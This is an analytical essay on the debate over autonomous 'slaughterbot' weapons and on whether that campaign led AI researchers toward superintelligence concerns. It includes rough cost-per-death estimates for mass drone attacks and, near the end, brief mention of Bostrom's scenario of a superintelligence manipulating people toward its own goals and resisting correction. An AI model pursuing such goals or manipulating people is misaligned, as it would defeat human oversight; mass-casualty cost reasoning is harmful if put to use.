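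By Russell's own reasoning, the argument applies only to large numbers of weapons. He told Crowder that anyone who makes a few dozen may as well fly them by hand, since human pilots are better at it for now. Autonomy becomes necessary at tens of thousands, when there are not enough pilots. The film's assassins would therefore gain little from autonomy, unless they feared that someone would jam or trace their radio signals. The ban Russell wanted on autonomous weapons would hinder the salesman's customers more than the people who attack Congress.

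### $400 a death

In a 2020 essay urging effective altruists to take autonomous weapons more seriously, Aguirre estimated the cost of killing people with them. He supposed that factories could eventually make the weapons for about $100 each. If half fail, each death takes two weapons, or $200. He doubled that to allow for delivery, which gives $400 per death and $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

He compared this with a nuclear warhead, which costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars after billions spent on development. A 100-kiloton bomb on the centre of San Francisco would kill an estimated 200,000 people. At Aguirre's price, drones that killed as many would cost $80 million, about as much as the warhead, but the country buying them would save most of the development cost. The salesman in the film quotes a similar rate. At $400 a death, his $25 million would kill 62,500 people, half of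 a city of 125,000.

All the inputs are guesses, and the result changes in proportion to each of them. If one machine in twenty succeeds instead of one in two, a death costs $4,000 and 100,000 deaths cost $400 million. The cost is the same if half the machines succeed but each one costs $2,000. If both less favourable guesses are right, the total is $4 billion, and drones no longer look like a cheap substitute for a bomb. Aguirre expected prices to fall and reliability to rise as the technology improved, which is reasonable for electronics.

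Reliability also depends on how the people under attack defend themselves. Aguirre's calculation has no separate figure for defence, so its failure rate must include machines stopped by nets, jammers and closed doors. When Russell told Crowder that a slaughterbot needs to be only 50 per cent reliable, he meant whether the machine does its job, but Aguirre's calculation holds only if half of the machines kill someone who may be hiding from them.

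### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, replied to the film in IEEE Spectrum that December. His think tank, CNAS, posted the opening of the article on its website as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In it, he granted that the film works very well as propaganda but thought it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

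Scharre agreed that the technology existed, but he disputed four of the film's assumptions. The blog Mind Matters, which sided with him, lists them in *Slaughterbots* (2018). The film assumes that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nothing can stop such drones, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Scharre said these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

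Scharre was most scornful about the film's treatment of defence. The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and trap small drones, and he thought something as simple as chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film. Its bigger drones blast holes in walls for the small ones to fly through, but Scharre's answer to that was to build more than one layer of protection.

Russell had said earlier that month the salesman would naturally boast that nothing could stop his product. But Russell did not know of an effective defence either. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large aircraft at a time, and the Pentagon had spent more than a decade looking for something better. Crowder suggested that defenders could send up their own swarms. Russell thought they might, but they would need a swarm waiting nearly everywhere someone could attack.

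Both sides have a point. A parliament can put wire over its windows and guards on its roof, so the attack on Congress is the easiest one in the film to prevent, but a city can't protect every bus stop and school gate that way. Scharre's chicken wire is therefore a good answer to the threat of assassination, but only a partial answer to the salesman's claim that his drones could kill half a city.

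Scharre and Russell were closer on terrorism than their exchange suggests. Scharre wrote that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already everywhere. Russell said much the same about chemical weapons, whose recipes anyone can look up. He argued that the treaty against them still works, because it keeps large quantities off the market and governments respond harshly to a state that uses small ones. So neither expected to prevent small attacks. They disagreed about whether large stocks would exist, and whether preventing them would require a treaty or only that armies take ordinary care with their own weapons.

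Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the machines in the film, because they are "fairly discriminate". The machines find and kill people without help. But under the Pentagon's definition, a machine sent to kill one named senator is arguably only semi-autonomous, while one sent to kill every man of fighting age is fully autonomous. A ban using that definition might cover the film's massacres but not its assassinations. To cover both, campaigners would have needed a treaty to say that choosing a face in advance is not enough to exempt a weapon.

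Russell, Aguirre, Tegmark and Ariel Conn of FLI replied in the same magazine in January 2018. They wrote that they and many other experts still found it "plausible" that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, a milder claim than the film's salesman makes. They argued that history contradicts the view that bans don't work, and called it wishful thinking at best to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

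Scharre closed the exchange in February. In a passage reproduced by CNAS (2018), he thought it significant that people could agree about what engineers can build and still disagree about what would follow, and he attributed this as much to sociology and politics as to science. Militants had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, and others had attacked an oil tanker in the Red Sea with remote-controlled boats. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but did not expect any by non-state groups to be large enough to count as mass destruction.

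### Range, shelter and alarm

Kyle Bogosian, who had already written at length on the sceptical side of the debate, answered Aguirre's 2020 essay with more practical objections, beginning with range. Micro-drones that cost $100 at the time could fly about 100 metres. Consumer models that could cover between one and eight kilometres cost from several hundred to several thousand dollars, and they carried neither a weapon nor the computer needed to find a target. On those figures, the real price would be at least several times Aguirre's.

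Next he considered how people in the city would respond. He guessed that a small drone would average 20 kilometres an hour between buildings, so a swarm released in one place would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. People would hear the first explosions, and phones would spread the news faster than the drones could fly. If the drones waited until they had spread out, people would notice them gathering. Even at lunchtime, most people are indoors or in vehicles, and those outside would only need to get indoors until the batteries ran out. Larger drones could break down barriers, but they would make the attack much more expensive and complicated.

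Bogosian also thought that making a few hundred thousand purpose-built killing machines would take industrial production beyond the reach of any terrorist group, and he did not believe that an army would build them and then lose them. He pointed out that three years after the film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like the ones it showed, which suggested to him that they were neither easy to make nor very useful.

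Aguirre replied that this analysis was itself speculative. It assumed that the attacker's technology would stand still while the defenders improved, and that governments would pay to protect every soft target. He compared the film to *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, which nobody calls wrong just because the war did not happen. He agreed that a rogue terrorist organisation was a smaller danger than a minor state that builds or buys the weapons. But he added that arms makers in China and Turkey already exported drones to war zones, and that states had passed weapons on to militants before, as Syria had to Hezbollah.

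Bogosian's objections are strongest against a single surprise attack on an open city, the scenario suggested by Aguirre's comparison with a nuclear bomb. They are weaker against a government that besieges or controls a town, because it can send machines out again the next day and people cannot stay indoors for months. Scharre has since moved closer to this worry. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation linked to effective altruism, he said that dictatorships sometimes fall because soldiers refuse to fire on protesters, and that automated weapons could take away their chance to refuse. He thought some Eastern bloc regimes might have held on longer if they had had such weapons in 1989. Firing on protesters is a much smaller attack than killing half a city, and it requires neither very cheap drones nor very many of them.

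Aguirre also made two arguments that do not depend on his $400 figure. He said that autonomous weapons could start or widen wars between major powers, and that a treaty on them would be practice for governing more advanced AI.

### How long it actually took

In 2017, Russell thought he and a few others could build, within a few months, a single quadcopter that would fly into a building, find a particular person by their face and hand them a rose. He said a high-quality, mass-produced weapon would need a wartime effort like the Manhattan Project, which he guessed would take less than two years. It would require good engineering but no scientific breakthrough, he said.

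Outside assessments partly supported the film. In December 2017 The Economist concluded that drones could not yet coordinate as they do in the film, and reported that one tiny aircraft from an American research programme became unstable in its own turbulence when it flew near a wall. But it expected slaughterbots to seem much less fictional by 2022 and doubted that arms control could hold them back. In April 2018 Swiss government researchers tested the kind of explosive charge shown in the film on a model head and judged that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

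No government is known to have run the crash programme, so nobody can say whether it would have taken two years. Bogosian counted this against Russell, but Russell was estimating how long the work would take if a government tried, not predicting that one would. Armies may not have pursued palm-sized weapons because they had more use for bigger ones.

The ambassador's forecast is easier to check, because he said that such weapons could not exist at all. The Turkish firm behind the Kargu had already unveiled it when he spoke. In 2021 FLI wrote, in answer to people who had called the film unrealistic, that slaughterbots had since appeared on the battlefield. FLI probably meant the Kargus in Libya, which may or may not have chosen their own targets. Its claim also did not contradict Scharre, who had never said that the weapons were impossible.

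The evidence from Ukraine is more direct. In June 2026 New Scientist published an account by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, of a trial about two years earlier near Bakhmut. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the drones flew into an area people had chosen, lost contact with their operators, then searched for targets and attacked without anyone's approval. Ukrainians later found wrecked vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. The account comes from a developer with an interest in the story, and many other weapons were in use where the bodies were found. If it is accurate, the first such killings came about seven years after the film. Ukraine has not adopted the method widely.

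Russia may have gone further. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to the New York Times as relayed by Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report. Ukraine has every reason to accuse Russia, but others can inspect the hardware. If Ukraine is right, this took less than nine years, not the 25 or 30 that Russia's ambassador predicted.

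In Zaporizhzhia, a machine missed a building and killed three people nobody had aimed at. That is closer to the accidents the Campaign had warned about than to the film, where the machines kill exactly the people their owners have picked.

Most drones in Ukraine are still not autonomous weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that both sides had tens of thousands of drones at the front, but that people flew most of them by remote control and the drones did not work together in any real sense. He expected cooperating swarms to arrive over several decades, mainly because armies are slow to buy new weapons and slower to learn how to use them. News reports often use the word "autonomous" more loosely. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African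 civil wars, although people fly many of those drones remotely.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is getting harder to see, though. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Мартищенко), a Radio Svoboda report on AI in the Ukrainian forces, describes a user delighted with software that can spot a target from a kilometre away, before the operator can see it, and mark it with a box. If the operator then decides whether to attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous at most. If he loses the signal or stops checking, that description no longer fits. An American company now offers 500,000 hours of combat footage from Ukraine to train military software that recognises targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Scharre's several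 decades may prove too long, since a war removes much of the institutional reluctance he was counting on.

### Nets, interceptors and cheap precision

Scharre said that every military technology has a countermeasure, and in this war the two armies have found several against small drones. He was right that a barrier as simple as chicken wire can stop one. A photograph with the Tu.no story shows a Russian drone, flown by a person, caught in a net that Ukrainians had hung over a road in Donetsk. Ukrainian soldiers also launch small drones to intercept other drones, much as Crowder had suggested to Russell.

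The countermeasures have not been enough, however. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that no army has found a weapon that stops drones. Ukrainian drones were hitting refineries and transport a hundred kilometres or more behind the front, and the Russian defence minister promised a new layered air-defence system by November 2026. These drones are larger than the film's, so the comparison is loose. But Aguirre's critics assumed that a city could improvise an adequate defence in a few minutes, while both countries have been defending themselves for years with every means they have.

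Drones have become cheap enough for almost anyone to attack a particular target accurately. DSHR's Blog's *Drones* (2024) estimated that the cost of precision strike had fallen by a factor of ten to a hundred, putting it within reach of individuals, but added that the war in Ukraine had not yet produced slaughterbots. *Moving Targets*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, warns that extremist groups could adopt the racing drones and long-range attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine. This is consistent with both Russell's and Scharre's views, but no terrorist group is known to have launched anything like the attacks in the film, which so far fits Scharre's forecast.

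Governments have since mass-produced small lethal drones, which Scharre had listed among the film's doubtful assumptions. But they built them to destroy vehicles and kill soldiers, and nobody is known to have stockpiled them for use against a population. A government that wanted to do so would now have the factories and trained staff that it would have lacked in 2017.

Russell's doubts about a ban within ten years, a period that ends in December 2027, still look justified. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the members of the CCW to negotiate binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They agreed only to keep talking until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

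## Did the weapons campaign lead AI researchers to wider safety concerns?

The campaign probably led only a few AI researchers to wider safety concerns, and even that is hard to show. Researchers who signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons later held very different views about superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most famous signatories who later warned of extinction, said that progress in AI had changed their minds. The campaign more clearly affected how researchers protest, since some later used open letters and pledges against other dangers.

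Nick Bostrom thought the weapons debate could either help or hurt his effort to draw attention to superintelligence. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of him, describes his dismay that AI researchers were much more concerned with the ethics of weapons, privacy and unemployment than with superintelligence. He feared that such worries would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", but allowed that it might be useful "to build bridges to these different communities".

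The entry-point claim is that opposing autonomous weapons led researchers to wider concerns about AI safety. If this is true, we would expect them to have opposed the weapons first, taken up the wider risks later, and named the weapons as a reason for the change. The order alone proves little, because AI advanced so much between 2015 and 2023 that many people would have become more worried anyway.

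### Which letter came first

Several of the best-known signatories of the weapons letter had taken up wider safety concerns first. FLI published its letter on robust and beneficial AI in January 2015, six months before the weapons letter. Russell drafted the January letter, and Demis Hassabis, Peter Norvig, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signed both.

Hassabis and his co-founders had thought about both subjects even earlier. According to Khatchadourian, they set two conditions when they sold DeepMind to Google, about a year before the January letter. Google could never use the laboratory's work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to true AI.

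The January letter is weak evidence about what its signatories believed, since people could sign it without taking superintelligence seriously. A proper test would count how many researchers who signed only the weapons letter joined the 2023 warnings of extinction, and compare them with researchers who signed neither letter. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Khatchadourian has a simpler explanation for why researchers were more willing to discuss the long term in January 2015 than they had been at the field's own panel in 2008–09. In between, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, began to work far better than most people expected. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe a picture would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that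 wrote captions for photographs. Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations, but Russell said that nearly all the colleagues he had asked saw progress they had not expected.

The two sides still did not trust each other much. Max Tegmark recalled that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks at the Puerto Rico conference to prevent fistfights. But leading AI researchers attended the conference, which took place before the weapons letter existed.

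### The argument after Buenos Aires

At the conference in Buenos Aires where Russell and Toby Walsh presented the weapons letter, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired a panel on whether anybody could speak for the whole field. That December Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) published ten short essays on the question as *Who Speaks for AI?*

Russell wrote that the roughly 3,000 researchers who had signed the letter by then spoke only for themselves. He wanted a scientific society with a broad membership and a democratic constitution to take positions on urgent issues such as autonomous weapons and automated mass surveillance. He cited as precedents the American Medical Association's ban on members taking part in executions, physicists' policy on nuclear testing, and the limits molecular biologists put on some of their own experiments in 1975. He thought a society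 that stayed neutral was still responsible for the predictable results. He did not mention superintelligence, although he had lectured on it in Cambridge that May.

Barbara Grosz of Harvard, a former president of the field's main American society, had also signed the weapons letter, but she urged caution. Members of a society may disagree about the facts of war or politics, on which they are not experts, and she thought it irresponsible to present the opinion of some as the opinion of all. She preferred the example of two British academies that published a book before Scotland's independence referendum to inform voters without influencing them. Members who wanted political action could work through advocacy organisations such as the Union of Concerned Scientists. Grosz supported the ban but did not accept even the next step Russell proposed, which had nothing to do with superintelligence.

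In his essay "Don't think of a Killer Robot", Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who was organising the programme for the 2016 conference, complained that press coverage of the Buenos Aires conference had been about autonomous weapons. He said the AI community was partly to blame for the public's preoccupation with "stopping evil AI". He and his colleagues chose "Human-Aware AI" as the 2016 theme to draw attention to the benefits. He saw killer robots and machines taking over the world as part of the same publicity problem. If many researchers reacted as he did, the campaign put some people off AI safety while attracting others to it.

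Wooldridge was annoyed by other public statements, in which famous scientists from other fields called AI an imminent threat to humanity. He did not believe it and wanted the societies to respond. He also accepted that some researchers would object to a society condemning autonomous weapons, because they would see that as politics. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the American society, wrote that the field had no consensus on military AI and that the society should organise debates. He and Eric Horvitz had already written an article to put long-term fears into perspective and draw attention to more immediate problems.

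None of the essays treats autonomous weapons as a reason to worry about superintelligence. Senior researchers wrote them five months after the letter, so they aren't evidence of what younger colleagues came to think over the following years. They do record one change, the American society's new ethics committee. Its co-chair, Francesca Rossi, wanted it to propose positions for the society to adopt. The weapons letter may have helped her case, but it didn't introduce her or Dietterich to the subject, since both had been in Puerto Rico in January.

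### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton is the best case for the claim that the weapons campaign led researchers to wider safety concerns, as he signed the weapons letter in 2015 and became the most famous scientist to warn of extinction in 2023. But he had doubts about controlling AI before he signed. In the first half of 2015, Khatchadourian watched him tell Bostrom at the Royal Society in London that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

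Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control its parents, and said less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He thus already accepted the central step in Bostrom's argument, but he was not worried because he expected true AI "no sooner than 2070".

In 2017, Hinton was still more concerned about autonomous weapons than about intelligent machines. His remark to that effect is the headline of BBVA's *Geoff Hinton* (2017), an interview he gave after winning a Spanish science prize. By then he had signed the letter against autonomous weapons and followed the debate for eighteen months.

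According to MIT Sloan, Geoffrey Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. In 2023 he changed his mind and left Google to speak freely. "I have suddenly switched my views", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), when discussing whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He now thought they were very close to doing so. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at his university summarises his new view as being that digital intelligence may have an unexpected advantage over ours. One advantage he often described was that many copies of the same model can share what each has learned.

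Hinton opposed the weapons first and took up the wider risk later, but he gave a reason other than weapons for taking it up. He still worried about weapons. In an interview that CTV News reported, he asked people to imagine something creeping up behind them, intent on killing them, and then turned to alignment as a separate danger. The two dangers are connected, since even a dictator with killer robots needs them to do what he asks. But Hinton did not say that thinking about the robots had led him to alignment.

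Bengio's path looks similar, though it is more plausible that the campaign influenced him. In 2015 he signed the weapons letter while dismissing talk of an AI apocalypse. He signed the founders' letter and the Canadian letter in 2017 and a pledge against the weapons in 2018. In 2023 he signed both of that year's main warnings about advanced AI. He explained on his website that ChatGPT had led him to cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between five and twenty years. As with Hinton, his views changed mainly on timing.

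By 2023, however, Bengio had been signing weapons appeals from FLI or its allies for eight years, and he knew the people at FLI who were asking for signatures on a letter about advanced AI. Knowing them may have made it easier for him to act publicly on his new worry, although it does not explain where the worry came from.

The shorter of the 2023 warnings was one sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority. It compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention autonomous weapons. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of a Harvard audience, lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the hundreds who signed. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, had been interested in the long-term danger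 since well before the weapons letter.

### Signatories who stayed sceptical

Other leading signatories opposed the weapons for years without coming to fear superintelligence. Oren Etzioni signed the letter around the time he called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", a phrase Khatchadourian quotes. In 2016 he polled the elected fellows of the American society to show that most experts agreed with him. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter thought superintelligence would never arrive, and about two-thirds thought it was more than 25 years away. Yann LeCun also signed in 2015, but he signed neither of the 2023 warnings and argued publicly that AI would not take over the world.

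Walsh is a harder case for the claim that the weapons campaign was an entry point to wider fears about AI. He organised the letters and spoke in Geneva, so he had more opportunity than almost anyone to develop those fears through campaigning. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), he said he first became concerned when he saw prototype weapons and knew how limited the software was. He put machines as intelligent as people 50 to 100 years away and said we would have to think about them then.

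Walsh expected to worry about incompetent weapons for the next ten years or so, and after that about competent ones. Competent weapons would change the speed and accuracy of war, and bad actors could remove their ethical safeguards. So he expected AI to become far more capable, but he still pictured people using it against one another.

FLI did not advertise a connection either. Ariel Conn, the podcast's host, told listeners that malicious AI was the last thing most signatories of the institute's new pledge were worried about, and that nobody thought the Terminator was in our future. Her remark is compatible with Bostrom's argument, because his paperclip maximiser bears no malice. But a researcher who signed after hearing it would have thought the campaign was only about weapons. Russell had also made *Slaughterbots* partly to stop people thinking of Skynet. The organisers' care in keeping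 science fiction out of the weapons campaign made it less likely to lead anyone to superintelligence.

Russell fits the claim only in that he named both dangers in public and told diplomats that the long-term one was a reason to ban the weapons. His concern about the long term went back to the 1990s, so if anything he moved from the general worry to the specific one about weapons.

### What surveys of researchers found

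A few famous people may not be typical of the field. Surveys cover far more researchers, but each records opinion at one moment, so none can show which concern came first.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers yet. In the summer of 2024 they emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation.

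None of the roughly fifty categories that O'Donovan and his colleagues used to code the answers is about weapons or war. They applied the nearest one, geopolitics, to 0.2 per cent of answers, though some military worries must have ended up under malicious use. One respondent in the malicious use category worried about what "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would do with AI, but not about a superintelligent machine going rogue. According to the entry-point claim, the first worry is a step towards the second, but this researcher considered both and accepted only the first. The survey also asked where governments should change their spending on AI research, and respondents were much less enthusiastic about military AI than about healthcare and education.

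The survey understates researchers' concern about extinction. It counts a respondent who thinks extinction is quite possible, but thinks about fake news more often, as worried about misinformation. About one in thirteen people replied, and two more years of rapid progress followed.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers asked instead for probabilities. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and his colleagues object that asking for a probability hides how unsure people are, and that the organisation that ran the survey focuses on existential risk. Both sets of results can be right, because a large minority of researchers may think a catastrophe is possible while very few consider it their main worry.

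O'Donovan and his colleagues also compared researchers who think artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, is inevitable with those who do not. Five per cent of the first group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with one per cent of the second. The gap is only four percentage points, but it fits what Hinton and Bengio said about themselves. People who expect very capable machines are more likely to worry about controlling them, whatever they think of weapons.

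Researchers disagree about military work in general, so even a widespread dislike of killer robots is weak evidence of their politics. In 2020 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, asked 160 AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that 38 per cent were positive and nearly 40 per cent neutral. The questions did not cover autonomous weapons, and one battlefield example was a headset that gives soldiers extra information.

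The survey that comes closest to testing whether the weapons campaign led AI researchers to wider safety concerns dates from 2019. It covered 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, particularly logistics. A strong majority also wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Both opinions were therefore common in the field four years after the weapons letter. But someone can want more safety research because software is unreliable. Opposition to the weapons was also too widespread to explain why some researchers feared superintelligence and others did not.

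### One community, several causes

If the weapons campaign did not cause the wider concern, so many of the same names may appear on both kinds of letter because one organised community was behind both. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) covers six years of campaigning by AI researchers, beginning with the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Cambridge existential-risk centre, described three strands: autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and protests by employees. He treated them as the work of a single community and did not argue that any strand grew out of another.

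One of two ideas Belfield borrowed from social science was the epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and a policy they want to promote. The nuclear scientists who influenced the 1972 treaty on missile defence were an example. Such experts are most persuasive when the issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach the people who decide, and when they agree among themselves. AI researchers had most of these advantages. They attended the same few conferences and published on the same free websites, and they had already organised a boycott of a journal that charged its readers.

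His other idea was that people who could build AI systems had bargaining power, because companies could not easily replace them and firms that sell to the public fear bad publicity more than firms that sell to governments do. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of AI workers said they had left a company because they thought its products might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

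On this account, researchers signed one letter after another because they belonged to a small, confident profession that was used to signing letters. That explains the overlap in names at least as well as the claim that the weapons campaign was their entry point to wider safety concerns. On this account, the community also shared habits more than beliefs about the future, which explains why LeCun and Bengio could sign the same weapons letter and disagree about extinction eight years later.

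Belfield wrote that AI researchers played key roles in getting the weapons adopted as an issue and in setting up the UN process. But he counted campaigners and staff of non-governmental organisations as members of the AI community, so he in effect credited researchers with the work of Human Rights Watch and its allies. The CCW had agreed in 2013 to discuss the weapons, well before thousands of researchers signed an open letter against them.

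He was more careful about the future. He expected the supply of skilled workers to grow and thought newcomers might not share the older members' norms. He also warned that people who wanted closer ties with the armed forces might be more united than those who opposed them. In an appendix he described AI weapons research in the United States as needing the consent of three parties: the government, the managers of AI organisations, and their employees, a significant group of whom refused at the time.

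That veto has since weakened. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) reports that technology companies used to keep military work as quiet as possible and now announce it. Google has a partnership with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and Microsoft and Meta have agreements with Lockheed and with newer military firms such as Anduril. The potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between 2022 and 2023. If the campaign had turned the field into a lasting political force, these partnerships ought to have been harder for the companies to make.

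### Letters, pledges and walkouts

AI researchers continued to organise against autonomous weapons in 2018. That April, 50 researchers promised not to work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because it had opened a research centre with an arms company and they feared it would build autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not. In July, FLI launched a pledge not to take part in or support making, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons. By the end of the month more than 220 organisations and 2,800 people had signed, including Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean, who ran AI research at Google. The 2015 letter had asked governments to act, but the pledge committed the signatories themselves, similar to the professional code Russell had suggested to Human Rights Watch in 2013.

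Google's employees had meanwhile found that they could apply more pressure by protesting against their own company. In March 2018 it became public that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used software to identify objects in drone video for human analysts and so was not an autonomous weapon. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In August the press revealed that Google was also developing a censored search engine for China. Two employees who circulated a letter against it complained that protesting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November some 20,000 staff and contractors went on strike for a day over sexual harassment.

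These employees moved from opposing military work to other causes, as we would expect if the entry-point claim were true, but the causes were censorship and working conditions. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, who work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, belong to the same tradition. They argue that AI researchers share responsibility for people whom AI-enabled weapons have already killed. They advise colleagues to refuse military money where they can, and they point to protests by employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft against contracts with Israel. They recommend the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as an ally and base their case on oppression and inequality, not superintelligence. For researchers like these, opposing weapons leads to criticism of companies and armies.

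In March 2023 FLI applied its methods to advanced AI, publishing an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Like the weapons letter, it was short and easy to quote, and it was signed by many researchers and a few celebrities. Musk and Wozniak, who had both signed in 2015, were among the first 1,100 prominent names, according to Fortune (2023). Russell and Bengio also signed, but Hinton did not. The letter was aimed first at companies, whereas the weapons letter had been about what armies might do. No major laboratory announced a pause in response.

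In October 2025 FLI went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that they could build it safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed it. In 2014 Bostrom had thought it rather idle to ask whether to stop building AI. Eleven years later an institute founded to reduce existential risk was asking for just that. Like the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots since 2013, it wanted to ban a technology before anyone had it. Rapid progress in AI is enough to explain why FLI thought a ban urgent, but by 2025 FLI also had ten years' experience of collecting signatures and asking governments to prohibit a weapon in advance.

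In at least one case, general concerns about AI safety led to concern about weapons. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff with safety as its stated purpose, refused to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. By March 2026, the Pentagon had barred the model and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the American advocacy group ARI (2026).

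## What did the two agendas share, and where did they part?

People who wanted to ban autonomous weapons and people who feared superintelligence both worried about handing decisions to machines, but they expected different things to go wrong. The campaigners feared weapons that make mistakes or obey a murderous owner, while Bostrom feared a machine that pursues the wrong goal too competently for anyone to stop it. This difference caused most of the friction inside the alliance. The two sides shared some ideas, above all human control, but alignment researchers gave that idea a different meaning when they adopted it.

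### What goes wrong, when, and who must act

When his publisher, Oxford University Press, asked Bostrom in 2014 whether people should stop building robots, he replied that his concern was not robots but "the mind that a future machine intelligence may possess". Even with no way to act on the physical world, a superintelligence might manipulate people into doing its bidding or giving it the equipment it needed. He thought films showed robot armies because a story needs human heroes with a chance of winning. He found another kind of scenario far more likely, in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead.

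If Bostrom is right, a treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence, because a machine could be dangerous without carrying a weapon. Alignment research would also do little about the weapons, since the drones in *Slaughterbots* already do what their owners intend. Research that made such drones more dependable would be useful to a dictator who had them.

The two problems are most alike when a weapon makes a mistake. Article 36 gave the example of a shell that looks for the heat of a tank's engine and could find a school bus instead. The designers wanted to hit tanks and used engine heat as a stand-in that software could check. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser goes wrong in a similar way, because its makers gave it a goal that was easier to state than what they wanted. The Campaign's first argument, about accidents, is therefore closer to the alignment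 problem than Russell's argument about mass destruction, which assumes that the weapons work, although the shell, unlike the maximiser, is too simple to resist correction.

The campaigners said the danger was immediate. In 2009 Noel Sharkey told journalists that it was "here today rather than in some distant future", according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). Bostrom said that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive and that people should spread their estimates over a wide range of dates.

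The two agendas' different timescales affected who could act. Diplomats could assess how far an existing weapon was from choosing its own targets and start to draft a rule. They could not usefully have drafted rules for superintelligence in 2015, because nobody knew what a safe one would look like. Bostrom's hopes therefore rested on researchers and their funders.

The two remedies also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Russell expected small attacks to continue under a treaty, as they have under the ban on chemical weapons, but would still have called the treaty a success. Bostrom argued that a single superintelligence with the wrong goal could end humanity, so a safety method might not save anyone even if most laboratories used it.

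### Russell's disagreement with the Campaign

Russell wrote in 2022 that the Campaign's focus on accidental targeting had been "a strategic mistake". He acknowledged that accidental targeting was also one of the main concerns behind the CCW's first discussion of the weapons in 2014. That concern had therefore helped bring about the meetings at which he spoke.

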